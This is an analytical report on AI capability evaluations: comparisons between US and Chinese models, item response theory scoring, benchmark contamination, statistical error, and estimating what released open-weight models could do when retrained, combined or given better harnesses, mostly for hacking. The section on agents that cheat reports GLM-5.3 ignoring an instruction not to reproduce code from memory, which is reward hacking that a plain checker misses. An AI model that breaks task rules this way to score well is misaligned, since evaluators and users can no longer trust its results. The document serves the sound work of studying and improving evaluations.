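| SWE-bench Verified | Software | Public | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
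| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Public | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Overall score | | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

Three of these benchmarks, PortBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, require the model to work through many steps with tools. CAISI gave every model the same simple harness, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool. It also capped the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A model that can run for a week will solve more than one that has to stop after an hour, so without a cap the results would depend partly on how long the assessor let each model run.

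Input is cheaper to process than output, and an agent rereads its own growing record at every step. CAISI therefore weights the tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose an agent writes 300,000 tokens and reads 200,000 different ones, but its rereading brings the total input to 20 million. Its weighted total is 300,000 + 46,000 + 400,000, or 746,000. That is within CAISI's cap of one million for PortBench and the hacking puzzles, but over its 500,000 cap for SWE-bench Verified.

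Equal token caps may not be fair, because token prices differ between models. *deepseek v4 thinks different*, a test of simulated break-ins, gives DeepSeek's models budgets of 5 million and 25 million tokens, and notes that cost, rather than an arbitrary number of tokens, limits most real use. At the prices CAISI lists, the imaginary agent's work would cost about $1.68 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $2.99 with GPT-5.4 mini, if all the rereading qualifies for the discount on repeated input. Someone with a fixed sum to spend could therefore run DeepSeek's model for longer.

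CAISI compared costs separately. It excluded American models that were much worse on public benchmarks or much more expensive per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks compared, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. But CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison shows the cost of solving a task but not how many more tasks could be solved by spending the savings.

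### Putting the scores on one scale

CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 and published a table of scores with no overall figure. Kimi narrowly beat GPT-5 on the SMT 2025 mathematics test, 93.1% to 91.8%, but lost badly on the hacking test Cybench, 40.0% to 73.5%. To judge how far behind Kimi was overall, readers had to decide how much each test should count. A plain average would not have settled that, because a point on a hard test may mean more than a point on an easy one.

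For its later reports CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the exam questions together. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as a question. It gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

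p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model's ability equals the task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. The odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e<sup>θ − δ</sup>. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some benchmarks older than the nine in the table. It weighted the five fields equally, and the benchmarks within each field equally.

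CAISI then stretched the scale so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds, as in the Elo ratings of chess players. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. The gap of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are 10<sup>460/400</sup>, or about 14, times as high. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. DeepSeek's are then 1 to 14, so it succeeds about 7% of the time. The same gap looks quite different on easier and harder tasks:

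| GPT-5.5's chance of success | DeepSeek V4 Pro's predicted chance |
|---|---|
| 99% | 88% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 0.8% |

These predictions apply to single tasks, and the average over a benchmark usually shows a smaller difference. If GPT-5.5 had a 99% chance of solving each of half the tasks in a benchmark and a 50% chance on each of the rest, it would average about 75% and DeepSeek about 47%. The real PortBench scores are similar, at 78% and 44%, so they are consistent with a gap of 14 to 1 even though they may at first seem too close together.

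The method also works when some results are missing. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the tasks in CTF-Archive-Diamond and used the fitted difficulties to estimate its results on the rest, so the 32% in the table is partly a prediction. This saves a lot of computing, but the prediction is reliable only to the extent that one number can describe a model.

### What the single scale hides

The formula implies that a model with a higher score is more likely to succeed at every task, but CAISI's table fits this badly. Opus 4.6 has 999 points and DeepSeek has 800, so Opus 4.6's odds of success should be three times DeepSeek's on every task. DeepSeek scored slightly higher on FrontierScience and on all three mathematics tests. Those leads are small enough to be luck, but the formula predicts a clear win for Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience. The 199-point gap comes from hacking, software and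 puzzles, where Opus 4.6 really is ahead, so it would mislead someone who wanted to know which model was better at science.

Giving the five fields equal weight is also a judgement, and other weights would be reasonable. An assessor who cared mainly about hacking would have put DeepSeek V4 Pro further behind GPT-5.5, and one who cared mainly about mathematics would have found them almost level.

CAISI uses the simplest version of item response theory, which assumes that every task is equally good at distinguishing strong models from weak ones. A task with a faulty marking script violates this assumption, because a strong model can fail it as easily as a weak one. The formula also does not account for guessing, although a model that picks answers at random on GPQA-Diamond will get some right however hard the questions are. More complex versions have extra terms for these effects. CAISI says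 it preferred the simple one because it was easy to use and predicted results well.

Using separate scales for separate fields partly solves this problem. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI fitted one scale for all fields and another for hacking alone. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking, it matched Opus 4.6, released only four months before GLM-5.2.

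However, a narrower scale may rest on very few tasks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places Moonshot's newer model on the hacking scale using only ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 tasks that all involve attacking V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The two institutes gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error because there were so few tasks, but this doesn't account for the possibility that the model is unusually good or bad at attacking browsers compared with other targets. They also tested the model on a simulated company network, where it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. This result is consistent with the ExploitBench result and easier to interpret.

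### Two months behind, or eight

DeepSeek published its own scores for V4 Pro, which CAISI interpreted as putting the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

Sampling error is too small to explain the difference. CAISI gives DeepSeek's score a margin of 28 points either way. If GPT-5 also scored near 800, the American leaders gained roughly 460 points in the eight months or so between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 57 a month. The margin equals about half a month of progress, whereas switching to a different set of tests changed the answer by six months.

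The two sets differ most in their hardest tests. On the three public mathematics tests in the table, DeepSeek scores within three points of GPT-5.5. The gap is 34 points on PortBench, nearly as wide on ARC-AGI-2, and slightly wider on CTF-Archive-Diamond. DeepSeek's report included none of these last three tests.

The table gives only weak support for the idea that DeepSeek trained its model on the public questions. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, and DeepSeek does as badly there as on the private tests. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, falls from 73% on SWE-bench Verified to 41% on PortBench, a slightly larger drop than DeepSeek's fall from 74% to 44%. Much of the pattern can be explained more simply by how easy the mathematics tests have become for leading models. Nearly all of them score above 90%, and as the formula shows, a large gap in ability produces only a small gap in scores near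 the top of a test. Training on the questions may still have helped DeepSeek, and every other developer, but measuring how much would require a private test of the same kind and difficulty as a public one.

CAISI's presentation also deserves some criticism. One of its charts puts benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, on which the model looks roughly level with American ones, beside a selection from CAISI's suite on which it lags. A reader could conclude that DeepSeek's selection was biased and CAISI's was neutral. CAISI responds in the caption that it committed to the whole suite beforehand. That supports the eight-month figure, which uses all nine benchmarks, including those where DeepSeek did well, but it doesn't make the chart a fair sample of the nine. PortBench, which adds a good deal to the gap, is also private, so DeepSeek cannot check its score there.

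Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.2 led to a similar disagreement. The company placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, well below even the older Opus 4.6.

Other estimates of the lag measure slightly different things. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts it at about four months. Stanford University's AI Index reports the gap in leaderboard points, which can't be converted to months without knowing how fast the leading models are improving. CAISI's estimate of eight months is for the gap between American and Chinese models. In practice this is close to the gap between closed and open-weight models, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but the two would diverge if an American company released a leading model's weights or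 a Chinese company withheld them. UK AISI's range of four to seven months covers only hacking.

So the figures of two, four and eight months may measure different things. The drop from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2 does not prove that Chinese developers were catching up, because CAISI changed its test suite between the two reports. The results for GLM-5.2 include ExploitBench and leave out ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which DeepSeek had done worst.

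### GLM-5.3 in several hands

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. CAISI published an assessment of the model's hacking ability on 17 September, and this was still the newest model assessment on NIST's list in late November. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

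At least three other organisations tested the same model that autumn. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking skills. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, and Mythos in 14%. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, about four months before GLM-5.3 appeared, so these similar rates are consistent with CAISI's estimate. The agreement is useful because Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result.

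The security research firm Irregular found a wider gap. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate test, though The Straits Times points out that the tests were not identical. Irregular was also comparing GLM-5.3 with a newer model than Mythos Preview.

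Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the government's information technology agency, published its own results on 30 October. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This figure is a ratio of test scores and would probably differ on an easier or harder test, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

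The four assessors disagree about the size of the gap, as expected from different tests, but all found that the model was a capable attacker. A single assessor could have made a mistake in serving the model or writing the tasks, but all four are much less likely to have made mistakes that biased their results in the same direction.

### Remembered answers and broken tasks

The questions in public benchmarks, and often the answers, end up on websites where developers collect training data. A model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. This is called contamination, and it can happen without intent to cheat. Having the model's weights isn't enough to tell whether it has happened, since developers usually keep the training data secret.

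SWE-bench Verified is a respected test that has aged badly. It consists of real faults from twelve public software projects, including Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The model must repair each fault, and test scripts check the repair. The projects are public, so the repairs that human programmers made are public too.

In February 2026, OpenAI audited the benchmark, which it had helped create, and decided that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. It also examined 138 of the 500 problems, all ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 had test scripts that rejected correct solutions.

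That is about 82 broken problems. If their scripts rejected every correct repair, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most about 84% on the full set. In the GLM-5.2 report, Mythos Preview scored 89.6% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. This doesn't prove that either model remembered the official repairs, because a faulty script may accept some correct solutions and reject others. CAISI also used 489 of the problems and describes its score as the share of test cases passed, which may allow partial credit. Still, a script that accepts only one way of writing a repair favours a model that has seen that repair over a more capable model that has not.

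CAISI kept SWE-bench Verified in both of its reports, alongside PortBench. The older SWE-bench Verified allows comparison with models from past years, but it showed a smaller difference between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8. They scored 75% and 87% on it, compared with 42% and 61% on PortBench. CAISI also notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it uses a different harness, instructions and token budget. Scores from different organisations' reports therefore can't be compared directly.

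### Agents that cheat

A model that answers multiple-choice questions has few ways to cheat, but an agent with tools can search the internet for the solution, alter the marking script or call on a stronger model for help. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets the result the test rewards while breaking the rules or missing the point of the task.

In tests separate from its simulated attacks, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce existing code from memory. The Straits Times reports that the model repeatedly did so anyway, and reached correct answers that way. A script that checked only the final answers would have marked them as successes. Irregular found the problem by examining how the model had reached its answers, which takes far more labour than running a script.

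How much this should lower an estimate of the model's ability depends on what the estimate is for. A remembered attack is still useful to a criminal targeting an old, unpatched system, but memory helps little with a flaw that no one has written about. The assessor should therefore report success rates with and without recall, and test on flaws discovered after the model's training ended. ExploitBench uses flaws from after 2023, which was recent enough for older models but may not be for one trained in 2026.

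Developers take precautions too. In its notes on the published model, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai reports limiting the agent in one test to a short list of websites needed to install tools, so that it couldn't look up answers. In another test, Z.ai removed the original checks against calling outside AI services because they had produced false positives. That may have been the right decision, but Z.ai was testing its own product, and a developer that relaxes a rule against cheating should expect others to repeat the test with the rule in place.

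### How much of a difference is chance

Even a sound test gives an uncertain score, because models choose their words partly at random and the tasks are only a sample of those the assessor could have written. For a test with n right-or-wrong tasks and a success rate p, the usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the 285 puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond, which gives a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, the same as CAISI reports. The true rate probably lies within about two standard errors of the score, between 34% and 45%.

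Small tests are much less precise. OTIS-AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so one lucky answer adds more than three points. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% (standard error 4.5) and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43.8% (standard error 5.4). The difference of about two points has a standard error of seven, so these scores don't show which model is better at the task. Assessors can get a more precise comparison from the same data by looking at the two models' results task by task, since both faced the same easy and hard tasks.

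Long tests with tools cost so much that assessors often run them only a few times. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and the best American model did so in seven of ten. On those numbers alone, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, which overlaps with the American model's range of 35% to 93%. The average number of steps completed is a better guide because it also counts the progress made in failed attempts.

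The standard error also doesn't account for differences in how a test is set up. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI reported 24% for the same model and benchmark. Chance could just about explain the difference, but so could a small change in how they ran the test.

NIST AI 800-3 argues that evaluations are statistically sounder when evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing their results. Without one, it is often unclear whether a margin of error describes how much the score would change if evaluators reran the same tasks or if they used new tasks of the same kind. The second margin is normally larger, and it is the one evaluators need to predict what an AI model will do outside the test. Running ExploitBench a thousand times would give a very precise score for attacks on the benchmark's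 41 flaws in one browser component, but would reveal little about attacks on a hospital's network.

The way an assessor counts successes can matter more than any of this. Irregular credits a model with a scenario if it completes it at least once, so a model with a 10% chance on each attempt has a 65% chance of earning credit in ten attempts. The average success rate is more useful to someone who wants a dependable assistant, while the chance of at least one success better reflects the risk from an attacker who can try again every night for the cost of electricity.

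## Estimating what released parts can do together

An attacker who can run a model repeatedly can also retrain it between attempts, give it better software or combine it with a second model. A score for one model in one harness doesn't measure the effect of these changes.

Combined capability is the most that someone with a given budget and skill can achieve by modifying and combining publicly available models, software and hardware. Assessors can't measure it directly because it depends on the best system anyone could build, and they can only test systems that someone has already thought of.

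### The best of everything someone could build

Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a person could complete one particular task. Let X(B, S) stand for every system that a person with budget B and skill S could assemble from public parts and afford to run, and let p(x) be the chance that system x completes the task. The combined capability is then

C(B, S) = the maximum of p(x) over every x in X(B, S)

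Testing one system gives p for that system. This is only a lower bound on the maximum, which may be much larger. If one modified model completes the task, people with that budget and skill can do it, but if it fails, some other system might still succeed.

The bound applies only to people who could have built the system in the test. A company that tests a model with private data and its own engineers may get a result that no hobbyist could reach, and a hostile government might still do better. An assessor therefore has to state the budget and skill behind the result.

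The definition also implies that publishing another model or tool can't reduce combined capability, since nobody has to use it. Combined capability can still fall if the task gets harder, for example when programmers fix the flaws that an attack relied on.

A small example shows how loose the lower bound can be. Suppose the task is to find a fault in a program and then repair it. Model A finds the fault 90% of the time but repairs a known fault only 20% of the time. Model B finds the fault 30% of the time and repairs a known fault 80% of the time.

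| Finds the fault | Repairs it | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% |
| B | B | 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% |
| A | B | 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% |
| B | A | 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% |

Each model alone finishes less than a quarter of the tasks, but together they finish nearly three quarters. The calculation assumes that success at one stage is independent of success at the other, and that B can take over A's work without loss.

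Assuming that A's and B's failures are independent makes little difference here. The pair would finish 70% of the tasks if A's failures all fell on programs that B could have repaired, and 80% if they all fell on programs that B would have failed to repair. The hand-over matters more. If B could understand A's description of the fault only half the time, the pair would finish 36%, and if B could understand it less than a third of the time, the pair would do worse than B alone.

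An assessor has to measure each stage separately to discover the 72%, which means giving B a correctly identified fault that it didn't find itself. Most tests of long tasks don't do this. In UK AISI and CAISI's simulated network attack, for example, if a model gets stuck at the tenth step, assessors don't learn how it would have handled the twentieth.

CAISI's overall score can't reveal such gains either, because it is based on the assumption that a model with a higher score is better at every task. If that were true, nobody would gain anything by giving one stage to the weaker model.

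### Training a finished model further

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 gives an idea of how much further training can add. It appeared about two months after GLM-5.2 and has the same base model. In its notes on *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every gain to later training. The company's figures for the two models are:

| Test | Type of task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 81.0 | 88.2 |
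| Terminal Bench 3.0 | Command-line work | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| CyberGym | Reproducing known flaws | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench | Exploiting flaws in one browser component | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | Writing exploits for known flaws | 29 of 869 tasks | 105 of 869 tasks |

The size of the gain depends heavily on the test. The score on Terminal Bench 3.0 rose sixfold, while the score on the older Terminal Bench 2.1, which was already high, rose by 9%. An assessor who used only the older version would have concluded that the extra training did little.

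Diario TI's *Z.ai presenta GLM-5.3 y aplaza sus pesos por una revisión de seguridad* (2026) warns that these are the maker's own results and don't replace independent tests with comparable budgets and harnesses. But the existing independent results support a large gain in hacking ability. UK AISI and CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench almost matches Z.ai's, and Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the ability to develop attack code had more than doubled.

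SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) describes how Z.ai improved GLM-5.2. The company put the model in simulated developer workstations and set it programming exercises, some of which took days. AI agents built the workstations and wrote the exercises, using real software projects as a guide, and another agent checked that each exercise had a solution. Two of the training tools, slime and SAO, are open source. An outsider trying to improve GLM-5.2 the same way would therefore have had its weights and some of the training software, but not Z.ai's exercises, chips or experience.

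According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Z.ai also admits that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", and it held back the weights for about two weeks of safety work. To estimate what GLM-5.2's weights might become, an assessor who tested that model in June would have had to predict a gain that surprised Z.ai itself.

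A year earlier, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI had tried to predict how dangerous a determined outsider could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversary with technical expertise, good training software, specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This adversary couldn't have trained such a model from scratch but could train it further. The researchers then trained the model as this adversary might, using OpenAI's own training methods, once for biology and once for hacking.

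In biology, the scores rose a good deal. On one set of questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing the refusals and adding a web browser. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The hacking results barely changed. On professional-level puzzles, the model's score rose by less than the margin of error, and no version completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser also helped little. Even after training, the model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something helpful only 4% of the time.

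OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained model had not reached "High" capability, the company's threshold for serious concern, in either field (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

The two projects suggest very different answers about hacking. This may be because gpt-oss failed mostly through general weaknesses. It misjudged time limits, mishandled tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon, and further training on 264 hacking puzzles did little to fix these problems. Z.ai's long programming exercises would have given its model practice in persisting with a task, which also helps in hacking. This is only a guess, since the projects also began with different models a year apart. If it is right, an assessor who retrains a model only on the dangerous skill may miss the training that would improve that skill most.

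OpenAI's study is another lower bound, although OpenAI called it a worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's full capability. They used fairly small training sets and simple harnesses, and they did not try specialised hacking software or combinations with other models. Even so, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release.

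### Changing the harness

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's hosted flagship model, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the text the model works from.

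The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models. The higher score is more relevant to combined capability, if the person in question can get the same software. GPT-6 Astra is a hosted model, and an open-weight model might gain much less from a similar harness. Still, the two scores show that changing only the software can turn a moderate result into an almost perfect one.

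Some other changes to a harness achieve very little. Wallace and colleagues let gpt-oss propose several next steps at each point in a hacking puzzle and choose the best, which raised its score by no more than four percentage points. They cite other research in which harnesses helped more by keeping track of progress and delegating parts of the work to additional agents, but they did not build such a harness themselves.

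A good harness often works with models from several companies. Z.ai ran many of its own tests of GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, a harness from its American competitor Anthropic. Those scores measure the model and harness together, although the table presents them as the model's. CAISI's plain harness allows cleaner comparisons between models, but because it is plain, its results may be further below what people can achieve.

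### Joining several models

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that held the top verified score on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark in February 2026. The system solved 72.9% of a set of puzzles its designer had not seen, while the best single-model entry, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 54.2%.

The system makes up to 29 attempts at each puzzle. In some the model gets the puzzle as text, in others as a picture, and in others it writes a program to produce the answer. If the early attempts agree, the system stops there to save money. Three separate runs of GPT-5.2 then review all the attempts, including their reasoning, and each picks the two most promising answers. The system adds up their votes and submits the top two, since the benchmark allows two guesses.

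The system uses three hosted models, but GPT-5.2 makes 21 of the 29 attempts. Google's Gemini 3 Preview makes seven and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 makes one. Land also tried a panel of judges from all three companies, which did worse than three runs of GPT-5.2. So the lead of almost 19 points comes from repeated attempts, different ways of presenting the puzzle and careful judging, as well as from adding other companies' models.

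The judges were useful because the most common answer to a hard puzzle was often wrong. On the public version of the benchmark, they got seven more of the 167 test items right than a majority vote would have. Anyone combining models needs a way to recognise the right answer when most of the models get it wrong, which can be harder than generating it.

Land's system cost $38.99 per puzzle, about 20 times as much as GPT-5.2 at its highest setting, which solved 52.9% of the puzzles at $1.90 each. Land's system scored 20 percentage points higher. The comparison somewhat overstates the cost of combining models, because OpenAI's service was unreliable and the $38.99 includes charges for many failed calls.

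Land finished the system in December 2025. In CAISI's tests the following April, GPT-5.5 alone solved 79% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, though CAISI may have scored them a little differently. So by combining models, Land got roughly the performance of the next generation of single models a few months before it was available to everyone. If people can get a similar advantage by combining open-weight models, these lag behind closed models by less than the four to eight months estimated from comparing single models.

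Land, an independent researcher, developed the system over several months with help from AI tools. He has published its code, so anyone can now try it with other models, including open-weight ones. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt reported in 2024 that people can also misuse models in combination, even when each model is safe alone.

### An older attempt at a common unit

A gain of 19 points on puzzles and a doubling on ExploitBench are hard to compare. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trained a model with computing power C, and a new tool then improved its performance. If the developer would have needed C′ to reach that performance without the tool, the gain is C′ / C.

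One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain on these tests was equivalent to increasing training computing more than 20-fold. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% as much computing as its original training.

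Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain of more than five, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Some techniques added nothing to the cost of running the model, while others multiplied it by a hundred or more. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate.

They also found some evidence of how techniques work together. Training a model on a carefully cleaned set of scientific texts produced a gain of more than 67 on mathematics tests. When researchers also had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, the gain on two such tests was more than 2,000. Both figures are minimums, so they don't show exactly how much the second technique added.

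An assessor today shouldn't apply these multipliers to a new model. Developers have since built several of the techniques, including step-by-step reasoning and tool use, into their products, so a 2026 model's score already includes some of the gain. The survey is still good evidence that people kept finding cheap ways to improve finished models, and that a model's first score seldom remained its best.

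### More attempts and more time

Someone who can keep trying needs only one success. If every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

because (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> is the chance that they all fail. At p = 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of success and fifty give 99.5%.

Assessors usually have to estimate p from a few expensive runs, and the formula magnifies their uncertainty. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts at the simulated network attack suggests p = 10%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 45%. Over ten attempts, the lower figure gives a 3% chance of at least one success and the upper figure almost 100%, so assessors can learn very little from the test about what a persistent attacker could do.

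More runs narrow the estimate slowly. Ten successes in a hundred runs would also suggest p = 10%, but the estimated chance of success within ten attempts would still range from 40% to 86%. At the usual 95% level, even ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a p of up to 26%, which would give an attacker a 95% chance of succeeding within ten attempts.

The formula can also mislead when an assessor applies it to the average score on a benchmark. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task in one half of the benchmark and a 0.1% chance for each task in the other half. Its average is about 10%, so the formula predicts that it will solve 65% of the tasks within ten attempts and practically all of them within a hundred. It will actually solve about 45% within ten and 55% within a hundred, because extra attempts hardly help with the harder half. The assessor should apply the formula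 to each task separately and then average the results.

Wallace and colleagues instead fitted a curve to their measured results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. They considered that number feasible for a well-funded group searching published software for flaws on its own computers. Hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention, so an attacker who wanted to stay hidden could make far fewer. The right value of k therefore depends on the attack scenario as well as the attacker's budget.

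Repeated attempts help most when the person can tell which one worked. A hacking puzzle has a definite solution, and a programmer can test whether a bug fix works, but many biology questions have no such check. When Wallace and colleagues had the model answer biology questions repeatedly and took the most common answer, its scores did not improve.

Models also complete more tasks when they have more time. Z.ai reports ExploitGym results for seven models with limits of two hours and six hours. With the longer limit, the models completed between 24% and 94% more tasks. GLM-5.3 went from 105 to 130 and GLM-5.2 from 29 to 39. An assessor who stopped every test after two hours would have underestimated all seven models, some by nearly half.

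Hours are also a poor measure of how much work a model can do, because a model on faster hardware does more in each one. Z.ai adjusted the limits for each model's normal speed, which was 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. At those speeds, GLM-5.3 could write nearly three times as much as Kimi K3 in two hours. Renting faster chips for Kimi K3 could narrow the difference without changing the model. An assessor should therefore report the tokens and money spent as well as the time.

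### Why nobody can try everything

An assessor with a list of 20 models, ten altered versions of each and 15 harnesses would have 3,000 possible systems. If a task has two stages and a different system can handle each, there are nine million ways to assign systems to the stages. Testing each assignment ten times, at $10 a run, would cost $900 million for a single task.

The real number is much larger, because further training alone can be done in very many ways. Casper and colleagues note that even a standard method can vary in its training data, the number of steps and how much each step changes the weights. They say that testing every variation would take a prohibitive amount of computation, and that nobody yet knows in general which ones an assessor needs to test.

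The assessor's task is less hopeless than the formula suggests, because attackers can't try everything either. In practice, the assessor has to find roughly what capable people will find in the next few months. But thousands of people experiment with released models, and only one of them has to find a good combination and publish it. A team with the budget of one attacker will usually find less than all of those people together.

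### Teams with fixed budgets

One substitute for exhaustive search is to give a skilled team a fixed sum and see how far it gets. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, offer a useful way to choose the sums. The social enterprise Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai wrote this guide together. It divides the people who might use a model into four groups, and an assessor could design a test for each:

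| Group | What it has | A matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Ready-made software | Popular published versions in common harnesses |
| Skilled developers | One machine and public training tools | Cheap further training and adjusted harnesses |
| Professional teams | Engineers who can retrain a model fully and build agents | Extensive training, custom harnesses and joined models |
| Well-resourced actors | Private data, and money and chips on a developer's scale | A study like OpenAI's, with the omissions filled in |

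Tse and colleagues point out that the groups aren't independent. A professional team can publish its altered model, and ordinary users can then download it without having the team's skill. A result for ordinary users may therefore become outdated suddenly, while the most demanding test gives an early indication of what they may be able to do later.

The team should report its results at several levels of spending. If performance stopped improving well before the money ran out, spending more on the same approach would probably have achieved little. If performance was still rising at the end, the lower bound is probably well below what the parts can do. The team should also list what it didn't try, as OpenAI's researchers did, so that another team can start there.

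Tse and colleagues want developers to judge a model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get it to do, and they treat tests of altered models as a necessary step before release. They are right to prefer these to tests of the original file, but they go too far in writing that such tests provide "tighter upper bounds". Altering a model and measuring the result raises the lower bound on what it can do, but doesn't show that nobody could do better.

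### Prizes

A prize pays people to search in ways the assessor would never have thought of. The ARC Prize Foundation's leaderboard already works a little like this. Anyone can submit a system, and the foundation runs it on puzzles the entrant hasn't seen. One independent researcher's submission scored almost 19 points higher than the entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The foundation also publishes each system's cost per puzzle.

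An assessor could offer separate prizes for the best result achieved for under $100, $1,000 and $10,000 using only released models. The results would show roughly how combined capability changes with budget, and the assessor would pay only for the winning entries.

Prizes are harder to use for dangerous skills, because the winning entry would show others how to produce them. The assessor could instead set harmless tasks that require similar abilities, such as long programming projects, though gains on those tasks might not carry over to dangerous ones. It could also accept entries in confidence from people it has vetted, but this would reduce the number of entrants, and the reason for holding a competition is to attract many.

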